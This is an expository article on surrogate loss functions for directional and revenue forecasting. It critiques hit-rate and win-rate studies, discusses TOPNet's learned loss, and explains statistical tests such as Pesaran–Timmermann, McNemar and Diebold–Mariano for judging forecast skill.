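A high F1 score is easy to get on an index that rises on most days, and company revenues pose a similar problem. Most large companies report more revenue than analysts expected, so a forecaster can be right most of the time by predicting a "beat" every quarter. In *Optimizing Forecast Combination Weights Using Exponentially Weighted Hit and Win Rate Losses*, Van Eijk and Ghosh trained surrogates for two measures that both reward this strategy, unlike the payoff chosen for TOPNet, an earlier neural network.

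### Hits and wins

Van Eijk and Ghosh combine several analysts' forecasts of a company's revenue into one. They started with the 25 largest technology companies, dropped two with short histories, and used quarterly data from 2015 to 2023. For each company they fitted a model on 12 quarters, forecast the next quarter, and moved the window forward one quarter. This gave 24 test quarters per company and 552 forecasts for each method.

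The combined forecast, in logarithms of revenue, is

w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k,

where x_j is the log of analyst j's forecast. The weights w₁ to w_k can't be negative and must add up to 1. The intercept w₀ is free, and a value of 0.01 raises the combined forecast by about 1%. The model uses only analysts who covered at least 90% of the window, while the consensus is the plain average of all analysts.

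A hit is again a forecast on the right side of the consensus, and a win is a forecast closer to the reported revenue than the consensus is. Both depend on the ratio

R = (actual − forecast) / (actual − consensus).

The forecast is a hit if R is below 1 and a win if R is between −1 and 1. Every win is therefore a hit, but a forecast that overshoots badly can be a hit without being a win. In the earlier example, with a consensus of 100 and reported revenue of 101, the forecast of 110 is a hit but not a win (R = −9). A forecast of 101.5 would be both (R = −0.5).

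### A logistic loss for hits and a Cauchy curve for wins

Van Eijk and Ghosh use the logistic loss for the hit rate. The outcome is 1 if the company beats the consensus and 0 otherwise. The formula above, with the same constraint on the weights, now gives the log-odds of a beat.

The win rate needs a different surrogate because whether a forecast wins depends on its size as well as its direction. The loss is 1 when z = |R| − 1 is positive and 0 otherwise. Van Eijk and Ghosh replace this step with the cumulative Cauchy curve,

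1/2 + arctan(z/c)/π,

where c is the width. A small width makes the curve sharp, as a large scale does for the sigmoid.

To set the width, they calculate z for every individual analyst's forecast in the training window, then solve for the width at which nearly all of the curve's rise falls between the lowest and highest z. In their illustration, z ranges from −2 to 5, and 99.5% of the rise must fall within that range.

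They chose the Cauchy curve over the logistic one because it follows the step more closely. Calculations for their illustration show that whether it does depends on how the two curves are matched.

| Curve | Width | Slope at the step | Height at z = 0.1 | Slope at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 0.022 | 14.2 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| Logistic, same range | 0.378 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.013 |
| Logistic, same slope at the step | 0.018 | 14.2 | 0.997 | 3 × 10^−48 |

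The Cauchy curve approaches 0 and 1 slowly, so it needs a very small width to complete 99.5% of its rise within the range. The logistic curve flattens much sooner and can do the same with a width 17 times larger. If the two curves have the same slope at the step, the logistic is closer to the step everywhere else. A forecaster can make either curve as sharp as desired, but only the Cauchy has a long tail, which still has some slope at z = 2, where an equally steep logistic curve has practically none.

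The data have little influence on the width. Because |R| can't be negative, z is never below −1, so the −2 in the illustration could not occur. With the 99.5% condition, the width is therefore at most about 0.016, however large the highest z is.

A loss this sharp is nearly a step function, so van Eijk and Ghosh minimise it with COBYLA, a gradient-free algorithm. COBYLA evaluates the loss at a few nearby points and fits a flat surface through the results. It then moves to the lowest point on that surface that the constraints allow within a small region, and shrinks the region when the moves stop helping. They also use COBYLA for the logistic loss, although a gradient method would work there because that loss is smooth and convex.

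COBYLA can still stop at a local minimum or on a flat stretch. The search starts from equal weights and an intercept of zero. Weights are published only for Cisco's last test quarter, where the ten analysts' weights in the undiscounted win-rate model are all between 0.096 and 0.105. Equal weights may be close to the best ones here, or the search may not have moved far from its starting point.

### The published results

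Van Eijk and Ghosh compare the surrogates with squared error under the same constraints, and with a Bayesian model that assumes normal errors. They also test whether recent quarters should count for more. A discount rate of 0 gives each of the 12 quarters a weight of 8.3%, while a rate of 1 gives the latest quarter a weight of 63%. The Bayesian model estimates its own discount rate.

| Method | Hit rate | Win rate |
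|---|---|---|
| Squared error, average of five discount rates | 79.7% | 61.2% |
| Surrogate (logistic for hits, Cauchy for wins), average of five discount rates | 79.2% | 68.7% |
| Surrogate, no discounting | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| Bayesian model | 82.4% | 62.7% |
| Last quarter's revenue as the forecast | 39.7% | 17.0% |
| Revenue a year earlier as the forecast | 28.1% | 6.7% |

Training on the Cauchy loss raised the win rate by 7.5 percentage points over squared error, but training on the logistic loss didn't raise the average hit rate. The logistic loss did better without discounting, but a forecaster would have had to choose that setting before seeing the test results. The differences in hit rate are also small compared with the noise, since a hit rate of 80% on 552 independent calls has a standard error of 1.7 points.

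The two naive forecasts are weak benchmarks. Revenue usually grows, so last year's figure is usually below the consensus and implies that the company will fall short. Reversing every call based on last year's revenue would give a hit rate of 71.9%. Van Eijk and Ghosh also cite AKAnomics, a revenue forecasting company that reports a hit rate of 66%, but it covers a different set of companies. They don't report the hit rate from calling "beat" every time, which would be a more useful benchmark.

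### What the hit-rate model learned

*Forecast Combinations Using Asymmetric Loss Functions with Applications in Revenue Forecasting*, van Eijk's 2025 master's thesis, contains the same study and also gives the results for each company. Unless attributed to another source, the figures below are calculations from the published tables, not results that van Eijk and Ghosh report.

For Cisco's last test quarter, the undiscounted hit-rate model has an intercept of −7.868. Cisco's quarterly revenue was near $13 billion, and the log of 13,000 (in millions) is about 9.47. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted average of the analysts' log forecasts is also close to 9.47, however the weights are distributed. The log-odds of a beat are therefore about 9.47 − 7.87 = 1.60, a probability of 0.83. The model would predict a shortfall only if the weighted forecast were below $2.6 billion, 80% less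 than Cisco's usual revenue.

The analysts' forecasts therefore have almost no effect on the predicted direction. If one analyst's forecast is 2% above the others, giving that analyst all the weight raises the log-odds by only about 0.02, which is less than half a percentage point of probability. The formula also omits the consensus, even though the model is supposed to predict whether revenue will be above or below it.

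The probability of 0.83 is very close to 10/12 because a logistic fit with a free intercept makes the average fitted probability equal the share of beats in the training data. The model has in effect learned that Cisco beat the consensus in ten of the previous 12 quarters. The intercepts for the four higher discount rates give probabilities of 0.89, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, all within a percentage point of Cisco's discounted share of beats if its two shortfalls came in the fifth and seventh quarters of the window.

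Without discounting, the model should therefore call "beat" if the company has beaten the consensus in most of the last 12 quarters. At discount rates of 0.75 and 1, the latest quarter has more than half the weight, so the model should repeat the latest result. The hit rates are consistent with this in two ways.

- At discount rates of 0.75 and 1, the hit rates are identical for 21 of the 23 companies.
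- An isolated shortfall causes one wrong call for a forecaster who always says "beat", but two for a forecaster who repeats the latest result. When the discount rate goes from 0 to 1, the number of wrong calls exactly doubles at ten companies. It goes from three to six at Microsoft, from four to eight at Apple and from six to 12 at Qualcomm.

Rapid growth can shift the model's prediction somewhat, since doubling a company's revenue adds 0.69 to the log-odds. But growth that analysts already expect isn't a reason to predict that the company will beat their forecasts.

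A better model would use the difference between each analyst's forecast and the consensus, and would let the data determine how strongly the log-odds respond. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 makes sense for a revenue forecast, but for log-odds it fixes the response at 1. Differences of one or two percent would need a coefficient in the tens or hundreds to affect many calls.

The Bayesian model is also close to a rule based on past beats. Its prior assumes forecast errors much larger than analysts actually make, so 12 quarters of data hardly change the weights, which for Cisco are between 0.095 and 0.104. The average estimate of the discount rate is between 0.0982 and 0.0986 for every one of the 23 companies, and the model's formula gives 0.098 with no revenue data. These low estimates would have been about the same whatever the companies had reported, so they don't support Van Eijk and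 Ghosh's conclusion that discounting doesn't help. The model does learn the intercept from the data, but this is roughly the average past surprise, so the model predicts a beat when past surprises have been positive on average.

### The hit rate from always calling "beat"

AKAnomics's 66% is about what a forecaster could get by predicting "beat" for every S&P 500 company. FactSet, a financial data company, reports that an average of 70% of S&P 500 companies beat revenue estimates over five years and 68% over ten. In an earlier quarter, FactSet reported a ten-year average of 64%. For earnings, *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018) counted negative surprises in 30.3% of reports from S&P 500 companies and 27.8% of those from NASDAQ-100 companies.

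The rate is probably higher for the 23 technology companies. The undiscounted logistic model and the Bayesian model have identical hit rates at 17 of them, averaging 87.5%. The simplest explanation is that both models called "beat" in every test quarter at those companies, in which case 87.5% is also the share of beats there. At the other six, the two models average 71% and 68%. If the share of beats at those six was between 55% and 80%, always calling "beat" would have been right 79% to 86% of the time across all 23. The published hit rates of 79% to 83% are therefore not evidence that the models can predict which companies will fall short.

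### How to win without reducing the error much

A forecaster can also achieve a high win rate simply by raising the consensus slightly. If the forecast is above the consensus by a gap g, it is closer to the reported revenue whenever that revenue is more than halfway across the gap:

actual > consensus + g/2.

The forecast therefore wins whenever the company beats the consensus by more than half the gap between the forecast and the consensus. Cisco's undiscounted win-rate model has nearly equal weights and an intercept of 0.008, so its forecast is about 0.8% above the consensus if the selected analysts agree with the rest. On revenue of $13 billion, the gap is $104 million, so the forecast wins if Cisco beats the consensus by more than $52 million.

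A forecast above the consensus wins more often when the gap between them is smaller. A forecast $1 million above the consensus would win almost every time Cisco beat the consensus, but it would reduce the error by only $1 million. If companies in the sample beat the consensus about 82% of the time, this rule would have had a win rate close to 82%, about ten points higher than the best published model.

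A larger gap between the forecast and the consensus may be more useful to someone who wants an accurate revenue forecast. FactSet reports that S&P 500 companies' combined revenues have exceeded estimates by an average of 1.9% over five years. Raising the consensus by about that much would often reduce the error more than a tiny adjustment, but it would improve on the consensus less often, because it is less accurate than the consensus whenever revenue exceeds the estimate only slightly. The Cauchy surrogate improved the measure that van Eijk and Ghosh designed it for, but that measure counts a negligible improvement as a full win.

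In the second part of the thesis, Van Eijk replaces the normal errors with skewed, heavy-tailed ones and forecasts the mode (the most likely value) instead of the mean. The version with asymmetric Laplace errors had higher hit and win rates than the Bayesian model described above. This change could help by predicting shortfalls or by putting the forecast above the consensus more often, but it isn't possible to tell which from the two rates.

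### TOPNet's payoff

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Based Learning via Task-Oriented Prediction Network with Applications in Finance*, forecast the revenue surprise itself, with about 4 million data points and a single model for all companies. They took their payoff from a real application.

- A forecast earns $3.78 if the predicted and actual surprises are on the same side of their respective medians for that quarter, and loses $4.62 if they aren't.
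- It earns another $1.68 if its error is less than half the size of the actual surprise.

The medians cover all companies in the quarter, so half the companies are above the median even when nearly all of them beat the consensus. A forecaster who can't tell the companies apart will be right about half the time and lose an average of $0.42 on the first part, where breaking even requires being right 55% of the time (4.62/8.40). Forecasting just above the consensus doesn't earn the extra $1.68 either, because the error is then almost as large as the surprise.

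This payoff is a staircase, so Chen and colleagues needed a surrogate. They tried absolute error, squared error, and a handmade surrogate that replaces each step with a tanh curve. If f and y are the predicted and actual surprises, each measured from its median, the smoothed first part is

−0.42 + 4.20 × tanh(k × f × y).

This is +$3.78 when the tanh is 1 and −$4.62 when it is −1. The published formula adds the $4.62 for a wrong call instead of subtracting it, presumably a misprint, because adding it would reward wrong calls. They searched for the best k and chose 100. As with GMADL, the sharpness of the curve at a given k depends on whether the surprises are in decimals or in percent.

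### Learning the surrogate from data

TOPNet uses a second neural network, the loss estimator, in place of a handmade formula. Training repeats these steps.

1. The predictor forecasts the surprise for a batch of examples.
2. The program calculates the true payoff of each forecast.
3. The estimator takes the forecast, the outcome and any other relevant information, such as the consensus, and adjusts its parameters to match the true loss more closely.
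4. The predictor adjusts its parameters by following the gradient of the estimator's output.

If the estimator reproduced the payoff exactly, its gradient would be zero almost everywhere, so the method depends on the estimator smoothing out the payoff's jumps. Chen and colleagues show that the true expected loss is at most the expected learned loss plus the average absolute difference between the two losses. This bound guarantees a low true loss only if the learned loss is low and the estimator is accurate for the forecasts the predictor is currently making, so the two networks have to train together.

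The predictor trains on an ordinary loss or the tanh surrogate during the first pass through the data, for the same reason that a sigmoid fit should start from a logistic fit.

Chen and colleagues trained each version 15 times with different random seeds.

| Training loss | Average profit per forecast | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $0.611 | 0.039 |
| Absolute error | $0.638 | 0.028 |
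| Tanh surrogate | $0.732 | 0.037 |
| TOPNet, started with squared error | $0.761 | 0.025 |
| TOPNet, started with absolute error | $0.762 | 0.023 |
| TOPNet, started with the tanh surrogate | $0.742 | 0.020 |

TOPNet's best version earned $0.124 (about 19%) more per forecast than a model trained on absolute error. Each additional percentage point in the directional hit rate is worth 8.4 cents, so a 1.5-point increase would account for the whole gain. The tanh surrogate alone achieved three quarters of the extra earnings. The remaining $0.03 is smaller than its standard error of about $0.04, so these results support training on the payoff but not the extra step of learning the surrogate. As with the EXACT results, the repeated runs measure only the variation from randomness in training.

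The results were similar on 1.3 million personal loans, where the task was to choose which applications to approve. Average profit per loan was $618 with the logistic loss, $770 with a handmade surrogate and $783 with TOPNet. The handmade surrogate was the expected profit if the bank approved each loan at random, with probability equal to the model's predicted probability of repayment. This amounts to a sigmoid loss weighted by profit. It achieved 92% of TOPNet's improvement over the logistic loss.

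### Learned losses since TOPNet

More recent methods differ in how much of the loss they learn. *Learning Differentiable Surrogate Losses for Structured Prediction* (2024) deals with outputs that have many connected parts. Its method first learns to represent each possible output as a point on a sphere, then trains the predictor to minimise the squared distance to the correct output's point. The loss stays fixed while the predictor trains, so the predictor doesn't have to adapt to a changing loss as it does in TOPNet.

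*Emulating Non-Differentiable Metrics via Knowledge-Guided Learning* (2026) considers scientific measures that involve counting or thresholds. It distinguishes between smoothing such a measure with a formula, as the tanh surrogate does, and training a neural network to imitate it, as TOPNet does. A formula is easier to check when the measure is as simple as a hit rate, but imitation is more useful when calculating the payoff involves a long program or a separate optimisation.

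*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) examines whether hand-designed losses such as SPO+ still have advantages when a forecaster can smooth the decision problem and directly minimise the regret from bad decisions.

*AlignedHPO* (2026) keeps an ordinary training loss but adjusts its settings using the gradient of a smoothed measure on validation data. One such measure is the AUC. For directional forecasts, the AUC is the share of pairs of one rise and one fall in which the rise has the higher score. The method smooths it by replacing each comparison with a sigmoid. A forecaster could smooth the hit rate in the same way and use it to tune, for example, the weight a loss gives to large moves. With only a few hundred observations, tuning one or two settings is probably safer than training a second network to learn the whole loss.

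## Checking whether the surrogate improved the calls

A lower surrogate loss is useful only if it comes with better calls on new data, and often it doesn't. *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance* (2017) warns that when the model has the wrong form, the error rate can rise as the training sample grows. The forecaster therefore has to measure the accuracy of the calls directly, which usually takes more data than a few years of daily returns provide.

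### Plotting both losses

Training software can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data (an epoch). The first check is to plot each checkpoint's surrogate loss and 0-1 loss on held-out data. This made-up example has five held-out days.

| Checkpoint | Margins on the five days | Average logistic loss | Wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −1.5, −3 | 1.31 | 2 |
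| Middle | 0.5, 0.5, −0.1, −0.3, −1 | 0.77 | 3 |
| Late | 1, 1, 1, 1, −8 | 1.85 | 1 |

From the early to the middle checkpoint, the loss falls because the two worst days improve so much, even though the third day's call becomes wrong. *Stability for the Training of Deep Neural Networks and Other Classifiers* (2020) gives a similar example, in which training loss and accuracy both fall. From the middle to the late checkpoint, two calls become right, but the margin of −8 alone adds 1.6 to the average loss.

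In real training runs, too, loss can worsen while accuracy improves, or the reverse. *Learning from few examples* (2022) trained networks to tell a person's sex from retinal images. Validation loss rose for most of the epochs, while validation accuracy rose with training accuracy. In *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026), training loss fell by more than 60% between epochs 6 and 9, but validation accuracy fell from 74.77% to 73.60%.

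If the held-out loss rises while the hit rate holds steady, the scores have probably become overconfident. Dividing them all by a constant can repair the probabilities without changing any calls. The problem is more serious if the held-out loss falls while the hit rate worsens by more than noise could explain. Minimising the surrogate then leads to the wrong rule, as in the ten-day example, and the forecaster should try a more flexible score, capped predictors or another loss.

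A rank correlation summarises the plot. The forecaster ranks the candidate models by each loss and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. A value near 1 means that the forecaster would choose much the same model with either loss. In the table the correlation is −1. The forecaster should leave out the earliest epochs, because both losses usually improve quickly from a random start, and including those epochs makes the correlation high whatever happens later.

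A low correlation may only reflect noise in the hit rates. Suppose the candidates' true hit rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and any two candidates disagree on 20% of 500 held-out days. The difference between two measured hit rates then has a standard error of 2 points. Even a surrogate that ranked the candidates perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the measured hit rates.

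### Choosing a checkpoint and settings

The criterion for choosing a checkpoint should match the target. CZAR, for example, lost its advantage on large moves when absolute error was used to choose its settings and stopping time. But Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't stop me now* that a matching criterion can work badly if it is also used to decide when to stop training.

One study trained networks on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, using three different losses, and measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test result fell short of the best in its run. When every run went to its full length, choosing the checkpoint by the target measure on validation data often did as well as choosing by a loss, or better. When training stopped after 20 epochs without improvement, the target measure sometimes did worse, probably because accuracy changes in jumps and can stay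 level for 20 epochs while the scores are still improving. No criterion was best everywhere, but it seems safest to train for a fixed number of epochs, keep the checkpoints and choose afterwards.

The raw hit rate is a noisy criterion for choosing a checkpoint on a short validation set. With 250 days, its standard error is 3.2 percentage points. If 20 checkpoints had no skill and made independent calls, the best would still score about 56% on average. Neighbouring checkpoints make mostly the same calls, which reduces this inflation, but chance can still easily determine which one scores highest.

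If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, the correlation between them is less noisy than the hit rate and can detect the same skill with only about 41% as many days of data. This advantage shrinks when returns have heavy tails. A trader who cares about the size of moves can use average trading profit instead. Averaging either measure over several validation periods makes it steadier.

### Comparing the hit rate with the base rate

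A hit rate means little unless it is above the base rate, the hit rate from always making the more common call, such as "beat" in the revenue forecasts.

The Pesaran–Timmermann (PT) test asks whether the calls and the outcomes are related at all. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, restate the test, which they first published in 1992. Let P be the hit rate over T periods, u the share of "up" calls and q the share of rises. If calls and outcomes were unrelated, the expected hit rate would be

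P\* = u × q + (1 − u) × (1 − q).

The test statistic is

PT = (P − P\*) / √(V − W),

where

- V = P\* × (1 − P\*) / T
- W = [(2q − 1)² × u(1 − u) + (2u − 1)² × q(1 − q)] / T.

W allows for the sampling error in u and q. The original formula has one more term, which is negligible unless T is very small. In large samples, PT has a standard normal distribution if the calls have no skill and the periods are independent.

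Here is an example with 1,000 days.

| | Price rose | Price fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call "up" | 390 | 310 | 700 |
| Call "down" | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is (390 + 150)/1,000 = 54%. Against 50%, this is 2.5 standard errors too high to be chance. But prices rose on 54% of days, so always calling "up" would have done equally well. For the PT test, P\* is 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.46 = 51.6% and the denominator is 0.0144, so

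PT = (0.540 − 0.516) / 0.0144 = 1.66.

The one-sided p-value is 0.048, which is weak evidence of a signal. The Python statistics library statsmodels computes the test, but its default two-sided alternative gives 0.097.

The signal doesn't improve the hit rate here because the "down" calls were right only half the time. It could still help a trader who buys on the "up" calls, 55.7% of which were right, and stays out of the market otherwise. The test doesn't work for a model that always makes the same call, because the denominator is then zero.

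*A trading approach to testing for predictability* (Anatolyev and Gerko, 2005) proposes a size-weighted counterpart to the PT test. It compares the average profit from trading on the calls with the profit expected if the same proportions of up and down calls were unrelated to returns. Anatolyev and Gerko find that it has more power than the PT test, which makes sense if calls are more accurate before large moves. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, a 52% hit rate over 2,000 days is 1.8 standard errors above chance, while the average profit is 2.2 standard errors above zero. If accuracy didn't depend on the size of the move, the average profit would be only 1.4 standard errors above zero.

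### When periods are not independent

The PT test can indicate skill where there is none if both the calls and the outcomes tend to persist. For example, eight consecutive quarterly calls of "growth above trend" may coincide with one long expansion, in which case they are closer to one success than to eight.

Pesaran and Timmermann simulated unrelated series and counted how often a test at the 5% level indicated a relationship. When each series had a correlation of 0.8 with its own previous value, the PT test indicated one in roughly 20% to 30% of cases. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014), in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*, also found far too many false positives and proposed a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data.

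Another remedy is to use a regression. PT nearly equals the t-ratio from regressing a 0-or-1 indicator of a rise on a 0-or-1 indicator of an "up" call. The forecaster can add past values of both indicators to the regression and use HAC standard errors, which allow for changing variance and for correlation between nearby periods. In the simulations, this brought the false positive rate close to 5%, except in samples of only 20 observations. For small samples, Bürgi developed a test that balances false positives and power better than existing tests.

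Daily share returns have little persistence in direction, so the plain test is usually adequate for one-day calls, but not for forecasts over longer, overlapping horizons.

### How many calls are enough

A hit rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.5/√n after n independent calls. With 2,000 calls, or eight years of trading days, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so a hit rate of 52% is within two standard errors of 50%. The next table gives the number of independent calls needed to distinguish a true hit rate from 50% with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

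| True hit rate | Independent calls needed | Years of daily calls |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 78 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 20 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 9 |
| 55% | 780 | 3 |

More forecasts don't always provide more information. A forecaster who predicts the next five days' return every day for 2,000 days covers only 400 non-overlapping periods. If the calls rarely change, the standard error is about 2.2 points, the same as with 530 independent calls.

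Related assets cause a similar problem because one market-wide shock can make many calls right or wrong together. If a forecaster calls k assets a day and the results for any two have a correlation of c, then n calls are worth about

n / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent ones. *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023) uses pooled versions of the PT test for many series at once, but pooling still has to allow for such correlations.

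In *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks trained on squared error. Convertible bonds are bonds that holders can exchange for shares. The test set had 29,514 forecasts for 90 bonds, but these fell on only 367 dates. None of the networks matched the share of rises, 52.07%, which the study used as its benchmark instead of 50%. The small and large networks that used past prices were right 50.53% and 49.57% of the time, and with more predictors they were right 47.67% and 47.59% of the time.

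The small price-based network called "down" 63.69% of the time. If its other calls were all "up", random calls in the same proportions would have been right 49.2% of the time, 1.3 points below the network's 50.53%. The PT statistic would be about 4.6, which is highly significant, if all 29,514 calls were independent. But with about 80 bonds a day, a correlation of only 0.06 between the results for bonds on the same day would make it insignificant at the 5% level. At a correlation of 0.3, the sample is equivalent to about 1,200 independent calls and the statistic falls to 0.9.

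Zhong and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for squared error, but not for the hit rate. They averaged the loss differences across bonds on each date before computing HAC standard errors. They also resampled blocks of ten complete dates, which preserves correlations between bonds and between neighbouring days. The small network's squared error was 0.35% higher than that of a no-change forecast, with a 95% interval from 1.27% higher to 0.57% lower. The networks did slightly better than the no-change forecast in the second half of 2024 but worse in both halves of 2025, so a test that stopped at the end of 2024 would have been misleading.

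### Comparing two losses on the same days

To check whether a new surrogate improved the calls, the forecaster should run both models on the same days and compare the days on which they disagree. Suppose a logistic fit and a sigmoid fit have these results over 2,000 days.

| | Logistic right | Logistic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid right | 880 | 190 |
| Sigmoid wrong | 150 | 780 |

The hit rates are 51.5% and 53.5%. Treating them as independent gives the difference a standard error of 1.6 points, which makes 2 points unremarkable. McNemar's test ignores the 1,660 days on which both were right or both were wrong. If the models were equally good, the other 340 days should split like coin tosses, so the test statistic is

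(190 − 150) / √340 = 2.17,

with a two-sided p-value of 0.03.

The Diebold–Mariano test subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each day and divides the average difference by its standard error. With 0-1 losses and independent days, it gives practically the same answer, 2.17. The test also works with size-weighted losses or probability scores, and HAC standard errors can allow for dependence between days. Coroneo and Iacone (2025) note that the errors of a good forecast q periods ahead should be correlated for at most about q − 1 periods, so the adjustment for a five-day forecast should cover at least four days.

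Coroneo and Iacone (2020) warn that even with the adjustment, the test can give badly distorted results in small samples. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the test also loses power as the differences become more persistent. Past a certain point, it can't detect a better model but still rejects equal accuracy when the two models are equally good.

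Paired tests need fewer days when the models disagree less often. Detecting a one-point improvement with 80% power takes about 13,300 days if the models disagree on 17% of them, as in the table, and about 3,900 days if they disagree on 5%. A forecaster with ten years of daily data therefore often cannot tell whether a new surrogate helped by a point.

### Correcting for the number of losses tried

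The p-value of 0.03 is valid only if the forecaster tried a single alternative to the logistic loss. If 20 models with no skill make independent calls on 2,000 days, the best will have a hit rate of about 52.1% on average. The chance that at least one of 20 independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of alternatives tried. With two alternatives, a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. Every scale, weighting rule and stopping rule counts as a separate alternative if the forecaster looked at its test result.

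Bonferroni's correction is too strict when the models make similar calls. White's reality check allows for the similarity by resampling blocks of days for all the models together. The forecaster subtracts each model's average gain over the benchmark, so that none beats the benchmark on average, and records the largest gain in each resample. The corrected p-value is the share of resamples in which this largest gain is at least as big as the best gain in the real data. Testing the chosen model on a final period not used to choose it also works, but few forecasters have enough data to make that period long.

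### Reporting more than the hit rate

A report on a directional model should give the hit rate with the base rate for comparison, a size-weighted result, and, if the model produces probabilities, a probability score with its own benchmark. If prices rise on 54% of days, a constant forecast of 54% has an average Brier score of 0.248, so the model has to beat that rather than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%.

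*The Quarter-Hour Effect* shows why one measure isn't enough. It forecasts the return in the first ten seconds of each quarter-hour for six cryptocurrencies, with about 117,000 test forecasts for each. The best model predicts the direction correctly 57.12% of the time on average. Its AUC is 0.60, where 0.5 means random ranking, and the matching return forecasts have an R² of 3.4%. The return forecasts based on past opening returns have a significantly lower squared error than a forecast of zero for all six currencies in Diebold–Mariano tests with HAC standard errors. Yet the average return in the forecast direction is only about 0.005%, a tenth of the standard fee for a single trade, so trading on the direction alone would lose money.

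Conversely, forecasts with hit rates near 50% can earn large profits before costs. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested large networks that are trained on many time series before being applied to a particular one. Their data covered daily share returns in 94 countries and regions over 34 years. The next table compares Chronos, one of these networks, with CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, on US shares. Each forecast used the previous 512 days. The portfolios bought shares with high forecasts and sold short those with low ones.

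| Model | R² | Annual return before costs | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 46.98% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, as published | −1.37% | 20.17% | 2.92 |
| Chronos, adjusted on financial data | −1.89% | near zero | at most 0.07 |
| Chronos, trained only on financial data | below CatBoost's | 36.84% | 5.42 |

CatBoost called the direction correctly about 51% of the time, and the version of Chronos trained only on financial data 51.36%. Yet the portfolio based on CatBoost's forecasts earned about ten percentage points more a year. Its return depends on how the model ranks shares against each other each day, which the hit rate doesn't measure.

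Trading costs removed much of the profit because the portfolios changed every day. Rahimikia and colleagues report that some models still had a positive Sharpe ratio with costs of 0.2%, but every model in their cost comparison lost money at 0.4%.
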